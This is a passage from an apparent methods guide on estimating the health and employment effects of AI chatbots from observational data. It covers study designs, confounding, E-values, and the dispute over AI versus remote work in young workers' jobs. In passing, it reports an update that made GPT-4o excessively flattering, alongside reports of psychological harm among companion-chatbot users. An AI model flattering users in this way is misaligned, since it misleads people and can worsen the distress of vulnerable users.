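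Non-users have no first day of use, so it is unclear when their follow-up should start. One solution is to imitate a new trial every month. Investigators take all the teenagers who qualify that month, follow them from the same date, and compare those who start using a chatbot that month with those who don't. The same teenager can be a non-user in the March trial and a user in the April one.

The analysis can estimate the effect of starting to use a chatbot or the effect of using it heavily all year. The second is harder to estimate because a teenager's loneliness in March may be a result of using a chatbot in February and may also lead to more use in April. Ordinary adjustment for loneliness would remove part of the chatbot's effect, and ignoring loneliness would leave the estimate confounded. One remedy is to weight people by how unusual their behaviour was. If 80% of lonely teenagers keep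 using the chatbot and 20% stop, each one who continues counts as 1.25 people and each one who stops counts as 5. Each group then represents all the lonely teenagers. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods of this kind.

Adolescent depression is common enough to make such a study feasible. If 10% of non-users and 12% of users become depressed within a year, a study would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 235,000 for the rare crisis in the first section. But Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health, and the AI companies hold the detailed logs of use.

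The method also can't correct for confounders that nobody recorded. Teenagers who are prone to depression may seek out a chatbot for support, and the listed confounders may not fully capture this tendency. AI use also varies with education. In the survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of those without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. A crude comparison of users with non-users would therefore partly reflect differences in education.

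### Spillovers between people and changing versions

One person's use of a model can change another person's outcome, as in the example of the two competing translators. The simple definition of an effect assumes that this doesn't happen and that the exposure is the same treatment for everyone. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI violates both assumptions.

The effect of one person's exposure on others is called interference. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 5% would become depressed in a year without chatbots. Half the pupils start using a chatbot and spend less time with their friends, who are the other half. The risk rises to 8% among users and 7% among non-users. The chatbot has therefore added 25 cases, 15 among users and 10 among non-users. Comparing the two groups would attribute only 5 cases to it, because the risk is only 1 percentage point higher among the 500 users than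 among non-users.

Comparing whole schools would capture both effects if some schools had little chatbot use. Even then, a pupil who never opens a chatbot may still read AI-written posts or see a news feed arranged by an algorithm. Parikh and colleagues call this ambient exposure and note that a single model update can change it for millions of people wherever they live. A claim about "using no chatbot" therefore describes pupils who may still be exposed to AI.

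The other assumption fails because a chatbot adapts to each user and its developer keeps changing it. If version 2 adds 8 admissions per 100,000 users a year and version 3 adds none, a study that covers six months of each will report about 4, which is wrong for both. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 Google Play reviews of the Character AI app to the app version current at the time and found that ratings rose and fell between releases. Ratings don't measure health, but they suggest that users notice the differences. An author can account for updates by defining the exposure by version, as the claim about M does. The differences between users remain, so the result is an average over the ways people used that version and may change if they use it differently.

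### Bans, launches and staged releases

Updates and bans also create opportunities, because they change exposure on a known date. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group whose access changed with the change over the same period in a group whose access did not:

effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group)

Suppose a country bans M and its psychiatric admissions fall from 50 to 44 a week per million people, while a neighbour's fall from 48 to 46. The estimated effect of the ban is −6 − (−2) = −4, or 4 fewer admissions a week per million people. The two countries may differ permanently in wealth or health care, as long as they follow parallel trends, meaning that without the ban admissions would have changed by the same amount in both.

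Italy's government banned ChatGPT over data privacy on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI cut off users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal and estimates separate effects for the ban and for its end. Estimating both is a useful check, because an effect of losing access should reverse when access returns. However, people can get around a ban, which shrinks the measured effect, as happens in a trial when the comparison group uses the model anyway. A ban also shows what happens when people lose a tool they have come to rely on, which may differ from what would have happened if they had never had it.

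A company can create a cleaner comparison by releasing a product in stages. Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the comparison group and finds that the tool changed the petitions but not their outcomes. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever method gave the most striking result. A second analysis gave consistent results using a synthetic control, a weighted blend of unaffected places built to match the affected ones before the change. But the comparison ended when Australia got the tool, and eleven weeks is too short to detect harms that develop slowly.

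Global launches are harder to study because they leave no unexposed comparison group. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compares academic papers from two groups of institutions before and after ChatGPT's launch, but does not present the result as an effect of using language models. Both groups could use ChatGPT, the data don't record who did, and some articles published in 2023 were probably finished before it existed.

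Trends may also have diverged before the launch. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) models the number of posts that community s received in month t, y(s,t), as:

log(1 + y(s,t)) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(g) × Post(t) + error

Here α is the community's usual level, γ is whatever affected every community that month, and Post equals 1 after the launch. δ is the effect on a group of communities g, relative to control communities. The researchers wanted to compare communities whose questions a model can answer with communities where people want support from other humans. The two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates close to the effects under study. If one group had been losing 2% of its posts a month relative to the other, comparing the year before the launch with the year after would show a relative fall of about a fifth, even if ChatGPT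 had no effect.

A shorter window leaves less time for trends to diverge. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) looks at seven-day windows around changes in the cost and quality of OpenAI's models, and compares unverified reviews with verified ones. Few other things will have changed in a week, but most harms to health would take longer to appear. If verified reviewers also use AI, subtracting the change in their reviews removes part of the effect.

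*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) is the study closest to the claim about psychiatric crises. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues identified Reddit users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika", referring to a companion chatbot, and compared the year before each person's first post in a Replika community with the year after. They matched users on earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of 5,657 to 6,770 people who had posted in communities about other chatbots, voice assistants, or films and cute animals. Software classified each post for signs of distress. Relative to the comparison groups, language about suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 among Replika users, and language about loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58. The paper gives these figures as percentages, presumably meaning percentage points.

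These figures don't establish that Replika made people lonelier or more suicidal. A person's first post in a Replika community doesn't mark their first use of the app, and distress may have prompted the post. Replika removed erotic role-play without notice in February 2023, a month into the period from which Yuan and colleagues drew their users, so some people may have first posted because the removal upset them. The researchers also analysed each person's entire Reddit history, which includes posts in Replika communities only from the first such post onward, so part of the change may come from people writing about a different subject.

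The loneliness estimate also depends on the assumption that Replika users would have become less lonely if they had not used Replika. Their loneliness measure hardly moved (+0.03), while it fell in all three comparison groups (by 0.30 to 0.47). Yuan and colleagues report that they checked for parallel trends before the start date, but matching can make the trends diverge afterwards. To match lonely Replika users, investigators have to pick ordinary Reddit users who are having an unusually lonely year, and many of those will recover the next year anyway.

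### When a change reaches everyone at once

If an update reaches all users on the same day, investigators can use an interrupted time series, which compares later outcomes with a projection of the earlier trend. Suppose weekly admissions rise steadily from 41 to 50 over ten weeks, then reach 59 the week after a chatbot update. Continuing the trend would give 51, so the estimated effect is 8 admissions. Comparing 59 with the ten-week average of 45.5 would have given 13.5.

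The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. Developers often violate the second assumption by changing several things at once. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports of harm, in which the onset of psychological harm clustered between April and September 2025. In April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the same month it introduced memory across chats. Timing alone can't separate the effects of these two changes, and the paper notes that the cluster may reflect growing use. If the number of users doubles and the risk to each stays the same, the number of harmed users will also double.

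Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, used this design on changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, such as the withdrawal of GPT-4o. They analysed 19 events and about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. In simplified form, their model for the expected level of distress on day t is:

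distress(t) = α + βt + λx(t) + D(t) × (θ + ψt)

D is 0 before the event on day 0 and 1 from then on. The first two terms are the level and trend before the event. The third uses posts about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for changes that affected Reddit more widely. The immediate jump is θ and the change in slope is ψ. Do and colleagues combined the events in one model so that they could estimate a typical jump instead of relying on a single date.

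Do and colleagues found immediate increases in language about anxiety, stress and suicide, and in the emotional intensity of grief. The increases in several kinds of distress were larger when a change removed something the relationship depended on. With only 19 events and four risk factors in the model, a few unusual events could produce this pattern. Selection also makes the typical increase look larger, because the study included an event only if there was evidence of a negative reaction, except when users lost a companion altogether. The people who post after a change may also differ from those who posted before, and angry newcomers can raise the average even if no regular member feels worse.

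The study estimates the effect of losing or changing a companion, and the effect of having one may be quite different. A critic could take the distress as a sign that the product creates dependence, and a developer as a sign that it was helping, since people who stop taking an effective painkiller also feel worse. The study bears more directly on claims about safeguards. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, after legal and regulatory pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Anyone who claims that such a ban reduces harm has to count the distress it causes.

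### Age limits and other instruments

When a chatbot has a minimum age of 18, a regression discontinuity design can measure the jump in harm at that age. People one month short of their eighteenth birthday differ little from people who turned 18 a month ago, except that only the older group is allowed to use the chatbot. The design assumes that everything else that affects the harm changes smoothly with age.

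Some teenagers will lie about their age and many adults won't use the chatbot, so investigators divide the jump in harm by the jump in use:

effect = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (A₊ − A₋)

Y₊ and Y₋ are the rates of harm just above and just below the limit, and A₊ and A₋ are the shares of people on each side who use the chatbot. Suppose there are 23 admissions per 10,000 people just above 18 and 20 just below, and that chatbot use rises from 10% to 40%. The estimated effect is 3 / 0.3, or 10 extra admissions per 10,000 users.

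The same formula applies to any instrument, meaning something that changes whether people use a model, affects the harm only through that use, and shares no cause with the harm. Turning 18 may fail the second condition. In England, many patients move from child to adult mental health services at about that age, and the move itself could change admission rates. If it accounts for 2 of the 3 extra admissions in the example, the true effect is 1 / 0.3, or about 3 per 10,000 instead of 10. Dividing by the change in use magnifies any such error, especially when that change is small.

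Outages are another possible instrument, since they interrupt use at times that users don't choose. But a failure at a cloud provider may also take down other services that people rely on, and an outage lasts only hours, so it reveals little about the effects of months of use. Both outages and age limits are weaker instruments when users can switch to a rival product. If teenagers barred from one chatbot use another, the share who use any chatbot hardly jumps at 18, and the comparison shows how one product differs from its rivals.

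The result also applies only to people whose behaviour the instrument changes. A study that uses an age limit may estimate the effect on 18-year-olds who would have used the chatbot earlier if they could, but it can't estimate the effect on 13-year-olds or 50-year-olds.

### Comparing people with themselves

Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves at other times, which removes the need to find a similar group. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference even if nobody recorded them.

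Suppose 200 people each had one psychiatric crisis in a year during which they used M heavily for three months. If M had no effect and crises were equally likely in every month, about 50 would fall in those three months. Instead, 80 do, and 120 fall in the other nine. The rate ratio is (80 / 3) / (120 / 9), or 2, so crises were twice as frequent during heavy use. Because the study includes only people who had a crisis, investigators must also know the ordinary rate of crises to turn this ratio into the difference that a board needs.

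The design assumes that no other cause of crises varies with use. This assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because people may turn to them when they are sleepless, newly bereaved or becoming manic. In the example, if dated records showed that 20 of the 80 crises began before the heavy use did, those 20 would be counted in the other nine months, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3. Investigators should therefore examine the weeks just before heavy use starts separately. A rise in symptoms in those weeks points to reverse causation or to a common cause such as a bereavement.

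Crises can also change later use. Someone who goes into hospital in March may never reach the heavy use that would have begun in June, and so is left out of a study that requires both a crisis and heavy use. The study will then count too few crises before heavy use, which makes M look more dangerous than it is. The design also works badly for slow harms. If months of use gradually worsen a person's depression or erode a skill, the harm will continue into the comparison periods.

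### Bounds for models nobody has tried yet

All of these designs need data on people who have already used the version being assessed, and a developer has no such data when deciding whether to release a new version. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) proposes a partial solution for models that advise professionals. The method uses a randomised trial of earlier models to calculate the best and worst average outcomes that a new model could produce.

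A developer might want to change the risk score at which a system alerts doctors about a patient, after a trial has compared the original system with no alerts. If the new threshold is higher, the trial included similar patients for every decision the system would now make, whether that is to send an alert or not. If it is lower, some patients will get alerts that no similar patient got in the trial, so the data don't show how they would fare. Chen and Oberst therefore let the outcome for these patients range from the worst possible value to the best.

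The analysis relies on three main assumptions. First, outcomes must have a known minimum and maximum. Second, when the model gives no alert, doctors must act as they would without it. Third, the same alert must do at least as much good when it comes from a more accurate model, because doctors trust that model more. Researchers can look for evidence against the last two assumptions if the trial included at least two models of different accuracy.

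A simulation in *Just Trial Once* shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for data on outcomes. The paper's values imply that one model predicts disease correctly 62.5% of the time and another 47.5%, but that about 48% of patients survive with the first and 71% with the second. Many of the more accurate model's alerts are for patients whom an alert hardly helps.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows the bounds by also assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. It also refines the assumption about trust, since a doctor who trusts a model more will be misled more when it is wrong. The method can work without a trial by treating pre-deployment records as a trial in which everyone was in the group without alerts.

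The tests used partly simulated data on American judges deciding whether to require bail. The score ran from 0 to 1, and was higher if the defendant appeared in court and lower if the judge required bail. The data came from a setting where no alerts had been issued.

| New model | Bounds from Zhang and colleagues | Width | Width with Chen and Oberst's method | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
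| Alerts when the risk score is above 3 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.696 |
| Alerts when the risk score is above 1 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 | 0.695 |

The older method's widths match the share of defendants who trigger an alert, 28.1% and 80.2%, because without data on earlier alerts it has to allow the full range from 0 to 1 for each of these defendants. Zhang and colleagues get smaller widths because they know which alerts would be correct. When they hid that information for defendants whom the judges had not released without bail, the width in the first test grew from 0.140 to 0.204.

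Even the narrowest of these bounds would be far too wide for the claim about M. If the outcome were a psychiatric admission, a width of 0.140 would span 1,400 admissions per 10,000 people, but the claim concerns 1 per 10,000. The added assumption is also risky in a safety case, because it assumes that correct advice never does harm. Researchers can test this by comparing outcomes in a trial, but not with records from before deployment, which contain no predictions. The assumption also requires every case to have a known correct answer that the model doesn't affect. A diagnosis or a missed court date may meet that condition, but a night-long conversation with a companion chatbot has no correct answer.

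## Testing for and bounding the confounding that remains

Matching and weighting can't adjust for confounders that nobody recorded, so most observational studies of chatbots will still have some confounding. Safety case writers can look for signs of it and calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the result.

### Choosing what to adjust for

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. To measure the effect of chatbot use on crises, investigators must block the paths that run through shared causes and leave open the paths that lead from use to crises. They block a path by adjusting for a variable on it, which means comparing people with the same value of that variable.

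| Role of the variable | Diagram | Adjust for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confounder | use ← earlier distress → crisis | Yes |
| Step on the way to harm | use → lost sleep → crisis | No, because this removes part of the effect |
| Common consequence | use → complaint to the developer ← crisis | No, because this creates a correlation |

The last row is the least intuitive. Suppose heavy users often complain to the developer about prices, and people who have had a crisis often complain about the crisis. Among people who complained, those who weren't heavy users are more likely to have had a crisis, because something other than heavy use must have prompted the complaint. In a study of complaints, heavy use will therefore seem to protect people from crises, even if it has no effect on anyone.

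Studying only a platform's own users can create the same bias. Company logs cover only active users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In their survey, 57% of American adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, so even the combined logs of every company would miss about two-fifths of adults. Comparing a platform's heavy users with its light users can also mislead.

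Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people are technology enthusiasts and 20% are distressed, and that the two traits are unrelated. Everyone with either trait joins a chatbot platform, and the enthusiasts become its heavy users. The 2,000 heavy users include 400 distressed people, while all 1,600 light users are distressed. If distressed people have a 5% risk of harm and everyone else has a 1% risk, the heavy users' risk is 1.8% and the light users' is 5%. Heavy use seems to reduce the risk by almost two-thirds, although the chatbot has no effect on it. The bias disappears in the whole population, because enthusiasts and non-enthusiasts both have a risk of 1.8%.

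AI can also be the confounder in a study of something else. Parikh and colleagues give the example of research on social media and depression that ignores the algorithms selecting what people see.

### When distressed people seek out chatbots

Distress is the typical confounder in studies of chatbots and mental health. Suppose 40% of 10,000 users were distressed before they started using M, compared with 10% of 10,000 non-users. Suppose also that M has no effect on the yearly risk of harm, which is 5% for distressed people and 1% for everyone else.

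| | Harmed users | Harmed non-users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Not distressed | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |
| Everyone | 260 of 10,000 (2.6%) | 140 of 10,000 (1.4%) |

The crude risk ratio is 2.6 / 1.4, or 1.86, but within each row the ratio is 1. To get a single adjusted figure, investigators can calculate what the non-users' risk would be if 40% of them were distressed. That risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1%, or 2.6%, the same as the users' risk.

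This adjustment is right only because the distress came first. Suppose instead that 10% of both groups were distressed at the start, and that M then made another 30% of its users distressed. If investigators recorded distress only at the end of the year, they would get the same table. But M would have caused 120 of the 260 cases among users, and adjusting for distress would hide all of them. Investigators can't tell from the table which of these happened, so a safety case should state when they measured each variable.

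Even when investigators measure distress at the right time, a poor measure leaves much of the confounding in place. Suppose they give people a questionnaire before anyone starts using M, and it identifies 80% of distressed people but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Adjusting for the questionnaire result lowers the risk ratio only from 1.86 to about 1.46. When a developer or critic reports that a study "adjusted for mental health", readers therefore can't judge how much confounding the adjustment removed unless they know how well the study measured mental health.

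### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome or exposure for which no causal effect is possible. If a study still finds an association, something other than causation must have produced it and may also have distorted the main result.

For a chatbot such as M, a good control outcome is harm in the year before a person first used it, since M can't have caused that harm. If the distressed people in the example were already distressed a year earlier, the future users would have had a 2.6% risk in that year too, and the future non-users 1.4%. A ratio of 1.86 before anyone had used M would be strong evidence that M did not cause the same ratio afterwards. The claim about version 3 of M excludes people with a recent psychiatric admission, so investigators testing that claim would need a milder control outcome, such as visits to a doctor for anxiety. They also can't use those visits as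 a control outcome if they have already adjusted for them, because the adjustment will have made the groups' visits look alike.

If M's developer admits new users gradually, the waiting list could provide a control exposure. People on the list want M for much the same reasons as people who have it, but they have had no contact with it. If they also have 1.86 times the risk of people who never signed up, the reasons for signing up probably explain the higher risk. The test is weaker if people on the list use another chatbot while they wait.

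Investigators sometimes use the control to correct the main estimate. If the main risk ratio were 3.0 and the control ratio were 1.86, dividing the first by the second would give a corrected ratio of about 1.6. This correction assumes that confounding distorts both ratios equally, which is hard to verify.

A control outcome is useful only if the suspected confounder affects both it and the real outcome. Otherwise, finding no effect on the control can give false reassurance. For example, investigators might compare rates of appendicitis in users and non-users because M can't plausibly cause appendicitis. But distress doesn't cause appendicitis either, so the two rates would match however badly distress confounded the main result.

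### The bounding factor and the E-value

If nobody measured distress at all, investigators can still ask how strong it would have to be to produce the observed ratio. Let *a* be how many times as common distress is among users as among non-users, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of harm. In the example *a* is 4 and *b* is 5. If a share *p* of users are distressed, then *p*/*a* of non-users are. When M has no effect, the observed ratio is:

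ratio = [1 + (b − 1)p] / [1 + (b − 1)p/a]

With *p* at 0.4, this gives 2.6 / 1.4, as before. The ratio rises as *p* rises, so it is highest when every user is distressed and *p* is 1. Substituting 1 for *p* gives the bounding factor:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

A confounder of this strength can inflate a risk ratio by at most a factor of B. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele published a general proof in 2016, which also covers confounders with many levels and exposures that do have an effect. Dividing the observed ratio by B gives the lowest true ratio compatible with the confounder. In the example, B is 20 / 8, or 2.5, so the lowest true ratio is 1.86 / 2.5, or 0.74. This is below 1, so distress could account for the whole excess, and the data would even be compatible with some benefit from M.

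The E-value turns this calculation round. It is the strength that a confounder would need if *a* and *b* were equal and B were just large enough to match the observed risk ratio, RR. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR. This rearranges to E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, whose larger solution is:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 1.86, E is about 3.1. An unmeasured confounder could explain the result away if it were about 3.1 times as common among users and multiplied the risk by about 3.1. Distress is strong enough, because it is 4 times as common among users and multiplies the risk by 5. If one of these two numbers is higher than 3.1, the other can be lower. For example, a confounder that multiplies the risk by 5 would need to be only about 2.4 times as common among users.

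Random variation weakens the result further. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio in the example runs from about 1.5 to 2.3, and the E-value for the lower end is 2.4. A confounder of that strength could shift the interval enough to include a ratio of 1, which means no effect.

Much larger ratios are harder to explain away. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a simpler form of the argument to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers had nine times the risk only because of some hormone, they argued, that hormone would have to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. Nobody had found such a hormone. When chatbots are the suspected cause, distress is a much harder alternative explanation to dismiss, because everyone knows that distress exists and leads to psychiatric harm.

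### Objections to E-values

Critics, including the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, worry that researchers will quote an E-value instead of thinking about actual confounders. The formula uses only the risk ratio, so two studies with a ratio of 1.86 get the same E-value even if one recorded participants' psychiatric history and the other recorded only age. Defenders reply that the E-value is meant as a starting point, and that researchers should compare it with what they know about likely confounders. This answers the objection only if researchers make that comparison, so a safety case that reports "E = 3.1" without estimating how much more distressed users are than non-users has not dealt with confounding.

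The E-value must also be compared with the confounding that remains after adjustment. In the questionnaire example, the adjusted ratio of 1.46 has an E-value of about 2.3. Although the study has already adjusted for most of the distress, what remains is associated with use more strongly than that. Among the people whom the questionnaire cleared, 12.9% of users and 2.4% of non-users are actually distressed, so distress is still more than five times as common among users.

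Another objection is that E-values make results look too fragile, because B is calculated for the most damaging possible distribution of the confounder. Suppose a genetic condition affects 3.2% of users and 1% of non-users, and multiplies the risk by 3.2. The condition is then 3.2 times as common among users, so both ratios exceed the E-value of 3.1. Yet it would produce a risk ratio of only 1.05, because it is so rare. Defenders of E-values accept this and recommend a fuller calculation when researchers know how common the confounder is. Exceeding the E-value therefore doesn't show that a confounder explains a result, although the E-value can still show that a confounder is too weak to do so.

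Several confounders that are each too weak to explain an association, such as loneliness, unemployment and poor sleep, might also be strong enough together. The mathematics allows for this, because *a* and *b* can describe all three as a single variable, but few people can reliably judge how strong the combination is. The E-value does not cover selection or measurement error, so investigators need separate bounds for those. A study that finds no difference has an E-value of 1, which cannot show whether confounding hid a harm.

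The E-value still helps a reviewer turn a vague objection into a factual question. The objection that users might have been different from non-users applies to every observational study, but a survey could check whether users were three times as likely to be distressed.

### The dispute over young workers' jobs

Economists are having a similar argument over whether AI or a confounder, remote work, has reduced employment among young workers.

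In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In the July 2025 data, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the divergence came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving. The economists call these findings descriptive rather than estimates of a causal effect.

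Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that such comparisons mix up the effects of AI with those of remote work. Junior staff are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when people work from home, so firms have less reason to hire them. The occupations most exposed to AI are also largely those that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. Lambert and Schindler use 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and measure hiring by the share of new hires who are junior.

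When they analyse AI exposure alone, a rise of one standard deviation predicts a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share. When they include both exposures, the AI estimate shrinks to 0.41 points, while the remote-work estimate shrinks only from 1.69 to 1.42. The arithmetic of omitted variables explains why. When two exposures are on the same scale, the estimate for AI alone is roughly:

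AI alone = AI adjusted + (correlation × remote work adjusted)

A correlation of 0.66 in the analysed data would give 0.41 + 0.66 × 1.42, or 1.35, almost exactly the figure they found. On these numbers, about 70% of the apparent effect of AI is due to remote work.

Both teams ran several tests, and they disagree most on the one that matters most.

| Test | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Lambert and Schindler |
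| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusting for remote work | The gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 17.9 points to 15.2 or 17.3, depending on the measure | The AI estimate falls by more than two-thirds |
| Adjusting for education | The gap falls to 9.1 points | Not a main test |
| Trends before ChatGPT | AI-exposed occupations rose and fell during the pandemic | Flat for firms' hiring, less so for advertisements by occupation |
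| Workers who should be less affected | No comparable gap among older workers | The outcome compares junior with senior hires |
| Actual adoption | Sharper declines in states that use AI more | Falls of about 1 to 1.3 points in firms that advertised remote jobs |

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, older workers serve as a kind of negative control. If a slump in the technology industry had hit whole occupations, older workers should have done worse too. But the test can't rule out remote work, which Lambert and Schindler argue also harms junior workers most. The finding that firms cut hiring instead of dismissing people is also consistent with either AI or remote work as the cause.

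Two other results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues are better evidence against remote work as the explanation. Among occupations that are hard to do from home, employment of young workers still grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to automate tasks rather than to assist with their work, a pattern remote work doesn't obviously explain. When the team copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as it could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two papers may therefore disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler's hiring records come mostly from online profiles and classify people by job title and work history, whereas the ADP records classify them by age.

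The ADP payroll data have a selection problem because the sample includes only firms that remained in it throughout the period, and few very small employers. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but in other industries some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms that ADP doesn't cover.

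Education shows how hard it can be to choose what to adjust for. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together reduces the gap to 8.0 points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 19). The education data date from 2017, so AI can't have changed them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that formal schooling teaches the kind of written knowledge that AI reproduces best. If a high share of graduates is part of what makes an occupation exposed to AI, adjusting for it removes some of that exposure. If it instead reflects separate damage to graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, leaving it out exaggerates the role of AI.

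Remote work creates a similar difficulty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If so, remote work confounds the effect of AI, and researchers should adjust for it. But AI adoption is then a step between remote work and hiring, so adjusting for it removes part of remote work's effect. A single model that includes both therefore can't estimate the full effect of each.

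Lambert and Schindler's test of actual adoption has the same weakness. They had no suitable data on whether firms used AI, so they matched firms on how exposed their occupations were to it. If firms that advertised remote jobs also adopted AI sooner, some of the fall in junior hiring could be due to AI. They also simulated random error in the AI measure and found that it rarely made an effect of AI look like an effect of remote work. But the error could be systematic, for example if the measure rates an occupation by what AI could do and firms in that occupation adopted it late.

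They also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to eliminate their estimates, using a method that resembles the E-value but suits continuous outcomes. In the models without remote work, a confounder that explained 0.4% to 2% of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome would eliminate the AI estimate. Eliminating the remote work estimate would take a confounder that explained 4% to 8%, which is still modest.

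### Evidence from unemployment and pay

Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment instead in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They used the US government's Current Population Survey for June to August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared 2026 with earlier summers. The rate was 7.3%, within the range from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026).

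Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. They did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work in an occupation.

This is compatible with the 19% gap. If 100 graduates who would have become programmers become sales assistants instead, employment in programming falls but the unemployment rate doesn't change. The ADP figures are consistent with such a shift, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Fairlie and Wu's finding counts against a claim that AI has left recent graduates jobless in unusual numbers, but it provides little evidence about whether they are in worse jobs. Fairlie and Wu also warn that 2026 may be the first year in which workplace use of AI was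 widespread enough for an effect to be visible.

Other research favours remote work over AI as the explanation for young workers' difficulties. Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026). Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely. In these studies, the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because the same occupations are exposed to both.

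The timing of the decline in junior hiring is less decisive evidence than it seems. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article by the economist David Deming in the newsletter Forked Lightning, dates the decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, who drew the chart he relies on, date the break to late 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the position of exposed occupations rose by 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by 30. A return to the earlier level could account for 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

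### Tests that could separate AI from remote work

The most informative occupations are those where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are fairly exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. Family therapists, lawyers and sales managers can often work remotely and are less exposed to AI. Junior hiring should fall most in the first group if AI is the main cause, and it should fall most in the second if remote work is. Both teams could run this comparison on their own data with the same definition of "junior", which would also show how much of their disagreement comes from the outcome they chose. However, few occupations have such clearly different exposures, and those that do may be unusual in other ways.

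Data on which firms use AI would help more, and Lambert and Schindler call for firm-level measures that vary independently of remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't add such data to their records because ADP removes firms' identities. But a simple comparison of adopters with other firms would again be confounded. According to Infobae, the economist Anders Humlum says that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions are also hiring most. That could mean that AI creates jobs, or only that growing firms have money for both.

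Researchers therefore need cases where one exposure changes and the other doesn't. When a company orders staff back to the office but keeps its AI tools, junior hiring should recover if remote work caused the decline, but not if AI did. When a company gives AI tools to some offices before others and keeps its remote-work rules the same, junior hiring should fall earlier in the offices that get the tools first if AI is the cause. Choosing those offices at random would provide the cleanest test, although it would miss jobs that moved to or from other firms.

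## Randomised tests of intermediate outcomes

When investigators cannot run a randomised trial that measures the harm, they can still randomise who gets the model and measure an intermediate outcome that may lead to the harm, such as how well people do a task or how lonely they feel. Randomisation removes the confounding described in the last section from the estimate of the model's effect on the intermediate outcome, but investigators still need other evidence to show whether that outcome leads to the harm.

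### The chain from access to harm

| Harm | What access to a model may change | What still has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
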